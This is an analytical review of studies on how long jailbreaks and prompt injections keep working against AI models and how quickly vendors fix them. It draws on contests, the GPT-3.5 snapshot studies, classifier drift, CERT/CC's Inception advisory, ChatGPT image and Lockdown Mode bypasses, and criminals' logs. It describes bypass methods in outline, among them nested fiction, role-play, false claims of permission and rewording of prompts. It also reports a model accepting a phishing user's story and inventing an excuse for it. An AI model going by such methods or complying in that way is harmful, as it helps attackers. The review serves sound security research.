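The organisers asked vendors to turn off any filters that normally protect their models. This made the comparison between models cleaner, but it also removed a layer of protection that many products have. The contest therefore can't show how many of the 8,648 successful attacks would have got past a product's filters. LLMail-Inject kept its filters on, which made it harder to attack.

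The organisers also turned off step-by-step reasoning for ten of the 13 models, so that models without that ability wouldn't be at a disadvantage. The highest-ranked technique imitated a model's reasoning, and Dziemian and colleagues say it is unclear whether it would work as well on models that actually reason. Many customers use such models with reasoning on, so the contest's ranking of techniques may not hold for them.

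The scenarios were simulated, and some were more realistic than others. Attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time when agents used ordinary software tools, 3.13% when they operated a screen and 2.51% when they wrote code. The coding scenarios used real transcripts of coding agents, while a language model generated some of the tool responses in the others. The researchers think the coding scenarios' realism may partly explain their lower rate, perhaps because the transcripts resembled material from the models' safety training. If so, results from the less realistic scenarios overstate the danger to real products.

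Players could also see the full conversation, which an outsider emailing a stranger's assistant could not. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public game closer to the outsider's situation. Irarrázaval invited people to email a working assistant, built with OpenClaw and running on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none of them got the secrets.

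At the 0.5% success rate that players achieved against Opus 4.5, 6,000 attempts would have produced about 30 successes. The attackers' lack of information can't explain the whole difference, because Opus 4.6 is a newer model and the task was different. Irarrázaval had also told the assistant not to reply to emails, so senders got almost no feedback. At first, the assistant read emails in batches, and a few obvious attacks made it more likely to treat the rest as attacks. Irarrázaval later had it read each email separately.

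The result is still a useful correction to the contest's numbers, because it shows that a few lines of security instructions and a robust model can withstand thousands of casual attempts. It leaves open what a skilled attacker could do after practising on a private copy.

### Newer models

TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Gray Swan's ART benchmark was replaced by a new one because Claude models had nearly reached the maximum score. In spring 2025, players had beaten every model in every ART scenario, so this is a large change in little more than a year. As with Gemini, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from specific patches and how much from generally better training.

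The new benchmark has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan, UK AISI and CAISI. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces the results from July 2026, which give the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
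| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Newer models aren't always more secure. Opus 5 was clearly more secure than Opus 4.8, but GPT-5.6 Sol was about the same as GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 Luna was much less secure. A customer who moved from GPT-5.5 to Luna would have more than doubled this measure of risk. Lakera's b3 benchmark showed a similar effect when developers switch to a cheaper model.

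Anthropic's lead in the table calls for some caution, because the company helped develop the benchmark and had received the earlier contest's attacks on Claude and the open models. If the benchmark uses similar attacks, Anthropic may have had a better chance than its competitors to train against them. The gap between 2.0% and 16.5% is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

These figures can't be compared directly with those for older models, because the attacks differ. Contest players' attacks on Opus 4.5 worked in 0.5% of attempts, and 2.5% of the rerun attacks worked on it. On another Gray Swan benchmark, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single very strong attack worked 4.7% of the time. These one-attempt success rates differ mainly because some attacks were chosen more carefully than others.

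On the same benchmark, attacks succeeded 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate within 100 attempts would be above 99%. The much lower real figure suggests that some goals were easy to achieve and that nearly every attack failed on others. A company therefore can't work out its risk from the one-attempt rate of 4.7% alone, and also needs to know whether its own application resembles the easy cases.

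A product can resist attacks better than the bare model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, according to Anthropic, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. With that few scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%, and Anthropic ran the test on its own software.

Attacks from the Arena now also reach vendors indirectly, through an automated attacker called Shade. Gray Swan trained Shade on techniques from the contests, and developers use it to test new models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Shade inserted attacks into 85 recordings of agents at work. The report advises caution in comparing models, partly because Shade had trained against Claude models. Shade may be less effective against models with different weaknesses, so if it succeeds less often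 against another model, the reason could be poor transfer rather than better security.

### Later contests

Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the indirect injection contest every quarter with new scenarios and current models. In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena and opened its largest contest so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored its $300,000 in prizes, and that new scenarios appeared each week until 2 November.

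Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that every model on the public Arena is a "guardrailed version". If "guardrailed" means that the vendors' filters are included, successful attacks in the new contest will be better evidence about commercial products than those in the previous one. But it could mean only that the models have had safety training, as the commercial models in the earlier contests already had.

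Attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Gray Swan says that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. A fall in success rates could therefore partly reflect a shortage of good attackers, which a criminal group that pays its own specialists wouldn't face.

In another contest, from 16 to 27 November 2026, players attacked 24 models. Gray Swan reports success rates per attempt from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, so players got past even the most robust model. The range in the earlier contest was similar, at 0.5% to 8.5%, but the tasks and players were different, so the similarity isn't evidence that security stayed the same.

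## Public jailbreak prompts tested on successive OpenAI models

Game organisers rarely retest old winning attacks on newer products, so the best repeated measurements come from jailbreak prompts posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. Researchers have tested the same prompts on successive OpenAI models, mostly through OpenAI's API for developers rather than the ChatGPT website.

These prompts don't come from games, and people wrote many of them for ChatGPT itself, so they are useful for measuring how long a bypass lasts but not how well an attack transfers from a game to a product. The sites also don't record how often a prompt failed before someone posted it. Vendors can read public forums, while Lakera and Gray Swan keep their strongest attacks private, so public prompts may stop working sooner than a winning attack that few people outside the game have seen.

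### Three versions of GPT-3.5

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The title comes from the well-known DAN prompts, which tell the chatbot to play a character with no rules. The researchers grouped similar prompts and took 55 from the 11 largest groups. They tried each one five times with each of 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, for a total of 107,250 attempts. They also tested 129 prompts from smaller groups.

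OpenAI offered dated versions of GPT-3.5, known as snapshots, so the researchers could repeat the test on three versions from 2023:

| Snapshot | Plain questions | 55 prompts, average | 55 prompts, best on each topic | 129 prompts, average | 129 prompts, best on each topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
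| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

Almost nothing changed between March and June. If OpenAI was already working against known attacks by June, as HackAPrompt's organisers suspected, that work had little effect on these jailbreaks.

In November, the average success rate of the 55 prompts fell to 10%, and 39 of them (71%) succeeded less than 10% of the time.

The plain questions, asked without a jailbreak, served as the control. The model answered about 41% of them because the list included topics it seldom refused to discuss, such as political lobbying and financial advice. The March version answered only 5% of the plain questions about illegal activity, and the 55 jailbreak prompts raised that to 52%.

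The control is also needed to judge how well the prompts transfer to other companies' models. The same 55 prompts raised the success rate on Google's PaLM 2 only slightly, from 52.8% for the plain questions to 55.5%. On GPT-4, they raised it from 44.2% to 68.5%. The best prompts did much better than the average on both models, so a few transferred well and many added little.

### Why the researchers suspected a hidden safeguard

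The November version answered plain questions about as often as before, so OpenAI hadn't simply made the model stricter about these topics. But using a jailbreak prompt now made an answer less likely. The model answered 10% of the time with an average jailbreak prompt, compared with 42% when asked plainly.

Shen and colleagues then attached harmless questions, such as a simple sum, to prompts that had stopped working. The model still refused to answer, evidently because of the jailbreak text. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had added a safeguard against known jailbreaks without announcing it.

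The safeguard could have been a separate filter or an effect of training. Either way, it probably caused few false positives, since people rarely need a long jailbreak prompt for arithmetic.

Three prompts from the smaller groups still worked more than 80% of the time in November. Two came from Discord servers and one from FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing website. They may have kept working because fewer people used them, giving OpenAI less chance to notice them. Three prompts are too few to show that prompts shared on Discord are more likely to escape notice, especially since half of the strongest prompts from the smaller groups came from Discord.

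OpenAI's safeguard stopped most of the exact prompts, but it was sensitive to wording. When the researchers used software to reword the 55 prompts slightly, the average success rate rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. That is still no better than asking without a jailbreak prompt, but the rate for the best prompts rose from 48% to as much as 86%. Fewer than ten rewordings were usually enough to beat a prompt's previous rate.

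OpenAI apparently made the change sometime in the 146 days between the June and November snapshots. Some of the prompts had been public since the start of the year, and nobody outside the company knows when it learned of each one. The time to fix is therefore unknown.

### Fortnightly tests and a delay for customers

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated a set of attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (later retitled *JailbreakRadar*). The set included the three prompts with the most votes on JailbreakChat, a website where users rated jailbreaks, along with encoded or translated questions and automated methods that keep revising a prompt until it works.

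On 16 February 2024, nearly every attack on GPT-3.5 became less effective. The three public prompts and most of the encoded or translated questions largely stopped working, while the automated methods GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP remained fairly effective. Attacks on GPT-4 weakened only slightly over the same period.

A change of model version explains the date of the sudden fall. Developers could request a particular snapshot or use the general name "GPT-3.5", which referred to whichever version OpenAI chose. Until 16 February that was the June 2023 version, and afterwards it was one from January 2024. The general name for GPT-4 referred to the same version throughout, so GPT-4 serves as a rough control. Its results stayed steady, which makes it unlikely that a change in the researchers' method caused the fall. Small changes from one fortnight to the next are harder to interpret, because GPT-4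 also judged the answers and could have changed slightly itself.

These dates also show that an available fix can take months to reach customers. The November snapshot already resisted most public prompts, but a company that used the general name stayed on the June version for another 102 days. Customers who chose an old snapshot could stay exposed for longer. The tests don't show which version the ChatGPT website used during those months, so the delay applies to products that other companies built on OpenAI's developer interface.

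Chu and colleagues found the same pattern in Meta's Llama 3 as in the November snapshot. Llama 3 answered 39% of their plain questions, but at most 2% when they added any one of the three public prompts. They tested Llama 3, which is an open model, without any external filter. Training alone can evidently make a known jailbreak backfire, so OpenAI's hidden safeguard need not have been a separate filter.

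### The life of a text and the life of a technique

A jailbreak technique can last much longer than a particular prompt that uses it, because an attacker can use the technique to write new prompts once the old wording stops working.

Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, compared old public jailbreak prompts with newly generated rewordings on the three GPT-3.5 snapshots of 2023. For each of Shen's 390 questions, Takemoto tried 24 public prompts and counted a success if any of them worked. The success rate fell from 77.2% on the March snapshot to 66.1% on the June snapshot and 51.3% on the November snapshot. An automated method that reworded each question for the model under attack, with up to 25 tries, stayed above 80% on all three.

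The old prompts seem to lose effectiveness much more slowly here than in Shen's study, mainly because each question had 24 chances of success. If each prompt had a 10% chance of working, independent of the others, the success rate would have been 92%. The actual rate was 51.3%, so the remaining successes were concentrated on certain questions.

The public prompts worked mostly on questions about milder topics. On the November snapshot, at least one of them succeeded for each of 93% of the health questions and 97% of the financial advice questions. For fraud, illegal activity, malware and physical harm, the rate was 10% or less, while newly written attacks succeeded on 60% to 77% of questions on those four topics. The overall rate of 51.3% therefore exaggerates the danger of the old prompts.

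The 80% figure probably also overstates how well the new attacks worked. Repeatedly softening a question can change its meaning, as Takemoto acknowledges, and a model judged whether each answer was direct enough. More importantly, the method was new, so OpenAI had no chance to respond to it in 2023. Its steady success shows that OpenAI's work against known prompts did little to stop an unfamiliar attack, but the method might still have failed against a deliberate attempt to block it.

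The fortnightly tests are slightly better evidence that jailbreak techniques keep working. PAIR was already public in 2023, and it was the only attack that didn't weaken when the general model name was switched to a newer version of GPT-3.5 in February 2024. OpenAI could have known about PAIR by then, but there is no sign that the company had tried to block it.

### How quickly a filter goes out of date

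A company can update a separate jailbreak classifier more often than it can retrain a large model. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) examines how often such a classifier needs updating. The researchers assembled 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023.

Most of the attempts came from archived copies of JailbreakChat. The researchers had no record of how often people used each prompt, so they estimated its popularity from votes. For each day they drew ten prompts, giving equal weight to hypothetical novices, who tended to choose prompts with many votes, and hypothetical experienced users, who preferred those gaining votes fastest. In the resulting data, one prompt after another became popular and was then replaced by others. This is a plausible model of how jailbreaks spread, but it isn't based on records of ChatGPT traffic.

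The researchers trained a classifier on the first month of data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They then retrained it every week, using its own predictions as labels so nobody had to label the new messages by hand.

| Classifier | Jailbreaks missed over the whole test |
|---|---|
| Never retrained | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly with human labels | 0.3% |
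| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 0.3% |

In all three rows, the allowed false positive rate is 0.1%. Even at that rate, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would wrongly flag 1,000 of them.

Retraining on its own labels worked because the prompts changed slowly, so the classifier was still right about nearly all of the next week's messages. It worked much less well from a poor start. With only one week of human labels and monthly retraining, the classifier caught 95.6% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.5% for one that was never retrained. (For this comparison the researchers allowed a false positive rate of 0.3%.)

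The low miss rates may also be partly due to repetition. About 3,000 of the 3,900 attempts came from 76 prompts with different harmful requests attached, and a classifier that has learned one of these prompts will probably recognise it months later. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the classifier and wouldn't try to evade it, but a determined attacker would try.

The retrained classifier did much worse on new techniques, catching only 10% and 14% of successful attacks from two automated methods absent from its training data. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second detector that ignores the wording. When a message gets a harmful answer, the detector separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and checks whether it also unlocks ten other harmful requests. This caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. The second detector needs more computation and acts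 only after the model has answered, so it would be better for finding new jailbreaks to train on than for blocking them.

### Old jailbreaks on consumer products

Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* tested 17 consumer products, with results as of 10 November 2024. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells protection against these attacks. Its researchers typed the attacks by hand into each product's website, using the default model.

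The study tested eight known strategies on 17 products. It used five prompts for each combination of strategy and goal and ran each prompt five times on every product, for a total of 425 attempts per combination. Every product failed at least some of the tests.

DAN prompts worked only 7.5% to 9.2% of the time, depending on the goal. Other role-play prompts worked 48.5% to 69.9% of the time, and prompts that put the request inside a story worked 52.1% to 73.9% of the time. DAN is a kind of role-play, so this is probably the clearest evidence from real products that a technique can keep working after its best-known prompts have largely stopped working.

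Unit 42 ran a single round of tests and doesn't report how the same products responded to DAN a year earlier, or how often they answered the plain requests. It also withholds the products' names, so outsiders can't tell which ones used OpenAI's models or repeat the test on them later.

Averages across products can also hide a serious weakness in one of them. An old trick for making a model reveal its training data worked in 2.4% of attempts, or about 10 of 425. Unit 42 found only one product still vulnerable, so the trick must have worked in about 10 of the 25 attempts on that product. Unit 42 suggests that products using older or private models may still be open to such attacks.

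In May 2025, Fire, Elbazis and colleagues reported in *Dark LLMs* that a jailbreak posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier still worked on many of the leading models they tested. A broader attack they developed from it worked on nearly all of them. Seven months is longer than the gap between the June and November snapshots of GPT-3.5, so vendors evidently don't stop every public jailbreak at the speed OpenAI managed in 2023.

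The paper doesn't list the models, give success rates or say whether the researchers used consumer products or developer interfaces. It is good evidence that an old public technique could survive, but it doesn't show how common that was or that vendors had tried and failed to fix the problem. When the researchers reported their attack, several companies didn't reply and others said it fell outside their bug-bounty programmes.

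Fire and colleagues also point out that nobody can patch the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. An old jailbreak can keep working on those copies indefinitely.

### Models of 2026

The more recent tests put less emphasis on old texts and more on attackers who keep talking. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report that the technology company Cisco published in May, tested 15 closed models through developer interfaces. They sent each model 2,006 single messages and, on average, about 466 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. These are some of the success rates:

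| Model | Single message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The results for the two OpenAI models show why a repeat test should include conversations. GPT-5.4 resisted single-message attacks better than GPT-5.2, and with about 2,000 attempts on each, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Against longer, conversational attacks, the two did about equally well. A company that moved to GPT-5.4 and retested only its old one-message jailbreaks would have seen an improvement and missed that a persistent attacker was about as likely to succeed as before.

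All three Amazon models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-message attacks. The two columns use different sets of attacks, so the number of turns may not fully explain why a model did better or worse in one column than the other. Turning on reasoning in Grok roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks, so one setting can make two products built on the same model differ greatly.

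Conley and Chang say their results don't describe finished products, which may have their own instructions and filters. They deliberately chose many difficult prompts, and the topics ranged from murder to profanity, so the rates are not estimates of how often people get dangerous information in practice.

In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco researchers had got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. According to the headline, success rates "hit 88%", but that figure matches the May report's result for Grok across all topics, so it is probably not a success rate for biological weapons questions for any of these three chatbots. Constantin also mentions the opposite problem, that Claude had blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention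 during a hantavirus outbreak.

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources. They wrote new versions of many of them because they expected vendors to have already patched the exact prompts. This was an assumption rather than a finding, but the GPT-3.5 studies and Unit 42's DAN results support it.

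In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations of these techniques on each of four models, and 500 that experts had put together. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations |
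|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |

Old techniques were therefore still very effective against two of the four models, at least when someone skilled combined them. Some of the techniques involve editing the system prompt or inventing earlier parts of a conversation, which developers can do but users of an ordinary chatbot usually can't, so these numbers don't apply directly to consumer apps.

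The researchers also tested some earlier versions. Expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3. A customer who checked only the biological attacks could have concluded that the new version had solved the problem.

Neither GPT-5.5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had a universal jailbreak in either set. Because none of the 1,000 random combinations was universal, the true share of universal jailbreaks is probably below about 0.3% for each model. Timm and colleagues did not test attacks that a program keeps revising in response to the model's answers. Such revision is how PAIR and Takemoto's method kept working on successive versions of GPT-3.5.

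## Bypasses reported to vendors in 2025 and 2026: fixes and repeat tests

A researcher who reports a bypass privately knows when the vendor learned of it, which the studies of public prompts could not establish. But for every case below, the published accounts lack a precise date for at least one of the events needed to calculate the time to fix.

### The Inception jailbreak

In March 2025, CERT/CC began telling chatbot makers about two jailbreaks that outside researchers had found. David Kuzsmar reported the first and named it "Inception", because it places one fictional scenario inside another. Jacob Liddle reported the second.

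CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services affected by the Inception jailbreak: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. Almost the same wording worked on all eight, which is close to transfer of the exact text and covers more companies than the Tensor Trust joke test did. But the advisory gives no success rates and no results for plain requests, and it describes the jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own".

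| Company | Notified in 2025 | Days until publication on 25 April | Published statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X (Grok) | 8 April | 17 | None |
| Microsoft | Missing | Missing | None |

The advisory says that various vendors made statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. However, it includes only DeepSeek's statement and lists every other vendor's status as "Unknown". Some of those vendors may have replied privately. The advisory gives no fix dates.

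CERT/CC lists DeepSeek among the companies affected by Inception but also marks it "Not Affected". DeepSeek had argued that this was a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural flaw, and promised to keep improving its model's security in general. A company that takes this view has no specific flaw to fix, so its time to fix may never be measurable. Fire and colleagues met a similar attitude from vendors that excluded jailbreaks from their bug-bounty programmes.

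According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item that links to an IEEE Spectrum article, a researcher described seven jailbreaks in July, two of which had worked on Claude. The researcher had reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". In late 2026, a few days before Anthropic's stock market launch, the researcher tried Inception again and found that the same prompts still worked. The item doesn't name the researcher, who is presumably Kuzsmar.

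If that is right, the text worked on Claude more than 18 months after CERT/CC notified Anthropic. It may not have worked throughout. Anthropic replaced its models several times in that period, so it could have fixed the problem in one model and reintroduced it in a later one. "Resolved" could also have meant only that someone closed the ticket. A test partway through would have helped to separate these explanations.

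The claim also rests on the researcher's word, in a second-hand account bylined "newsbot". The account doesn't include the Claude model, the number of attempts or the answers. Its examples of the seven jailbreaks' output range from petrol bombs to uranium enrichment, with no indication of which came from Claude. This matters because Anthropic's deployed classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, so a petrol bomb recipe would have been a failure of Claude's safety training, and the classifiers could still have been working as intended.

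The researcher complains that even a basic blacklist would have blocked the prompts. Such a filter would take little effort and should produce almost no false positives, though Anthropic may have thought it pointless because rewording would evade it. Even so, "resolved" was a poor description if the reported text still worked.

### Two image bypasses in ChatGPT

In 2026, Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, reported at least two ways to make ChatGPT produce forbidden images. The first produced sexualised images of real and fictitious people. According to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), the company discovered the problem on 1 January, told OpenAI on 28 January and published on 19 February.

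Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. Mindgard then changed the prompt slightly and still got graphic violent images. The article gives no dates for OpenAI's reply, the fix or the repeat test.

The second bypass was a small variation on a harmless prompt that had gone viral. It produced violent and sexual images that the researchers hadn't described in their request. OpenAI's safety documentation describes two relevant layers: text classifiers that screen requests and a reasoning model that checks images before the user sees them. The prompt sounded innocent, so the text classifiers had little to detect. The failure of the image check is more worrying, because the violent and sexual content was visible in the images regardless of the prompt.

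Mindgard reported this bypass in May and at first received only an automated reply. OpenAI acted after Mindgard went to the BBC, according to *Достатньо одного промпту* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. An earlier InternetUA article, *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), reports that by 18 June OpenAI had announced extra safeguards against this type of request. Mindgard was already claiming to have found ways round them.

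The first change therefore came at most 48 days after the report, counting from 1 May. The actual interval could be much shorter, because the day of the report is missing and OpenAI may have acted before its announcement. It may also depend more on when a journalist contacted OpenAI than on how long the engineering took. OpenAI had answered the BBC, but by 22 June, when Mindgard published its own account, it had apparently not replied to Mindgard's report.

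It is less clear whether the change counts as a fix. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) also reports Mindgard's claim that small changes to the prompt still worked, but none of these accounts gives a success rate. If the safeguards reduced that rate from nine in ten to one in 50, for example, OpenAI could fairly say that it had acted, even though Mindgard had got through again.

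Even a small count would be more useful. Malwarebytes cites a test in which xAI's Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%), and another five days later in which it did so for 29 of 43 (67%). If the underlying rate had not changed, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Without similar counts for ChatGPT, even this rough a judgement isn't possible.

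The accounts also disagree about which model was affected. InternetUA reports that it was GPT-5.4, the second most recent version, while TechCentral.ie reports that it was the current version of ChatGPT. If a repeat test used a different model, a different result could be due to the change of model or to a change in the safeguards.

Mindgard sells testing, so it has a commercial interest in reporting that a fix failed. When Mindgard (2026) announced in August that it had raised $30 million, it advertised that it had found more than 150 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in products from companies including OpenAI. OpenAI's decision to add safeguards is evidence that the original problem was real, but only Mindgard has claimed that the safeguards failed.

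### Lockdown Mode and flaws in ordinary software

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle sensitive information. It limits or turns off features that connect ChatGPT to the outside world, such as live web access and Agent Mode. OpenAI announced the setting for enterprise customers in February and, in an update, announced its extension to personal accounts on 4 June (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026).

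ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is meant to block the last step of a prompt injection attack, in which the model sends private data to the attacker. OpenAI says in its help pages that the mode doesn't keep prompt injections out of the material ChatGPT reads.

The security company Check Point found a way around Lockdown Mode through a different feature. ChatGPT can display a preview of a web page inside a sandbox, which is supposed to isolate the page from everything else. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), the sandbox's permissions allowed pop-up windows to escape it, and Lockdown Mode's restrictions didn't apply to content in those windows. In the desktop app, an attacker could use this to steal data from a chat without the victim clicking on anything.

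OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and Check Point's findings became public 48 days later, on 5 November. Check Point retested the flaw and confirmed the fix, according to Duggan (2026) in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*. OpenAI made the change on its own servers (TechRadar, *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*), so customers didn't have to install anything.

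The time to fix is unknown because the date of Check Point's report to OpenAI is missing. The report concerns Lockdown Mode, so it can't be older than that setting. This gives an upper limit of about seven months, which is too loose to be much use. The 48 days before publication measure how long Check Point waited to publish, not how long OpenAI took to fix the bypass.

Check Point also found another ChatGPT flaw. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that a single malicious prompt could have turned a conversation into a hidden channel for leaking messages and files. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February, but the date it was reported to OpenAI is again missing.

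Engineers can fix a flaw like the pop-up one more definitively than a jailbreak, because whether a window escapes the sandbox doesn't depend on the page's text. After correcting the permission, they can repeat the test under the same conditions and expect the same result each time. They can also run the test automatically before every release, which should reveal an update that reintroduces the flaw.

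A repeat test can't be as conclusive for a jailbreak, because retraining only changes the probability of a bad answer and testers can't try every possible message.

This is why Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. If software reliably removes the way to send data out, an attacker can still manipulate the model but can't use it to steal the data.

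The certainty applies only to the route that engineers have closed. A week before Check Point's publication, Parameter Labs described a different flaw in the same preview feature, which could let an attacker take over the account of someone who opened a shared chat and clicked on the preview. A successful repeat test of Check Point's flaw would not have shown whether the flaw Parameter Labs described was still there.

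Some bypasses involve both software and a model's response to language. AI companies send some of a model's step-by-step reasoning to developers in encrypted form. Researchers found that all the models in a family used the same encryption key. This let the researchers give a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model in the same family and jailbreak the weaker model into printing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the easiest to attack. In a passage Willison quotes, the researchers say that every provider acknowledged their report and that the same attacks then stopped working.

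This case is a useful counterexample to Inception, though its dates are also missing. The strong model's hidden reasoning could leak even if that model wasn't vulnerable to the jailbreak, so a customer may need to know about models other than the one they use. Giving each model its own key would be a stronger fix than training the weakest one to refuse, but the quoted passage doesn't include what the companies changed.

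### What criminals typed

The bypasses above came from researchers, who have good reason to look for new tricks. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, examined what attackers had typed into AI tools. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor log users' prompts, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers had exposed their logs online by mistake.

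Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, reports that users usually got help simply by saying they were allowed to do the work. Some claimed to own the equipment they were attacking. Others called the task a hacking competition or a bug bounty, or split it across several sessions. Talos found no elaborate encoding, and few of the techniques it describes would win a difficult contest.

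One person with little programming knowledge asked for a tool to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test their own defences. The model built a basic version, and began to object only when the conversation suggested that the person controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs. A test that scored only the last few replies would have recorded repeated refusals.

In another case, a model described a bulk email scheme as "phishing-adjacent". The user then claimed that the addresses belonged to former members of the user's own website. The model accepted this without evidence and invented an explanation for file names that suggested otherwise. The user needed persistence and a plausible story, so the case resembles Cisco's multi-turn tests more than a contest won with a single clever message.

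These logs are evidence that real attackers don't always need the techniques that win games. Requests for hacking help are unusual, however, because a legitimate security tester may ask for the same thing, and the model has to rely on the user's claim of permission, which it usually can't check. No similar excuse would justify revealing a game's password or giving a stranger instructions for a chemical weapon, so players who face those guardrails need more elaborate tricks.

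Attackers also have no reason to use a difficult method while an easy one works. If vendors' models stopped complying with users who simply claim to have permission, some attackers might turn to techniques from games, and others would switch models. Talos saw one person abandon a model that refused and complete the work with an uncensored one.

The builder of one criminal platform avoided refusals by replacing openly malicious verbs with neutral ones. Players in Anthropic's 2025 challenge had succeeded with a similar method, replacing dangerous words with harmless ones.

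The sample is biased because it includes only people who left their logs where Talos could find them, and more careful attackers may use better techniques. Talos doesn't report what share of requests the models refused, so readers can't calculate an attack success rate from its finding that guardrails gave little protection. Talos's parent company, Cisco, also sells security products.

Plain claims of permission may be harder to patch than an odd string of characters, because a filter that blocked them all would also block honest security testers. Checking users' identities would probably work better, but Axios reports that some attackers appeared to be using stolen business accounts and access keys. Such an attacker might inherit the real customer's permissions, and closing the account would also harm that customer.

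### Whether these repair times are typical

The following table gives the known dates for the vendor cases. "Missing" means that the accounts cited above don't give the date or event.

| Case | Discovery | Report to vendor | Vendor's reply | Fix | Repeat test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception on Claude | Missing | 6 March 2025, from CERT/CC | Marked "resolved", date missing | Missing | Same prompts reportedly worked, late 2026 |
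| First ChatGPT image bypass | 1 January 2026 | 28 January 2026 | Said it was fixed, date missing | Missing | Altered prompt reportedly worked, date missing |
| Second ChatGPT image bypass | Missing | May 2026, day missing | Automated reply, date missing | Safeguards added by 18 June 2026 | Altered prompt reportedly worked, by 18 June |
| Hidden channel in ChatGPT | Missing | Missing | Missing | 20 February 2026 | Missing |
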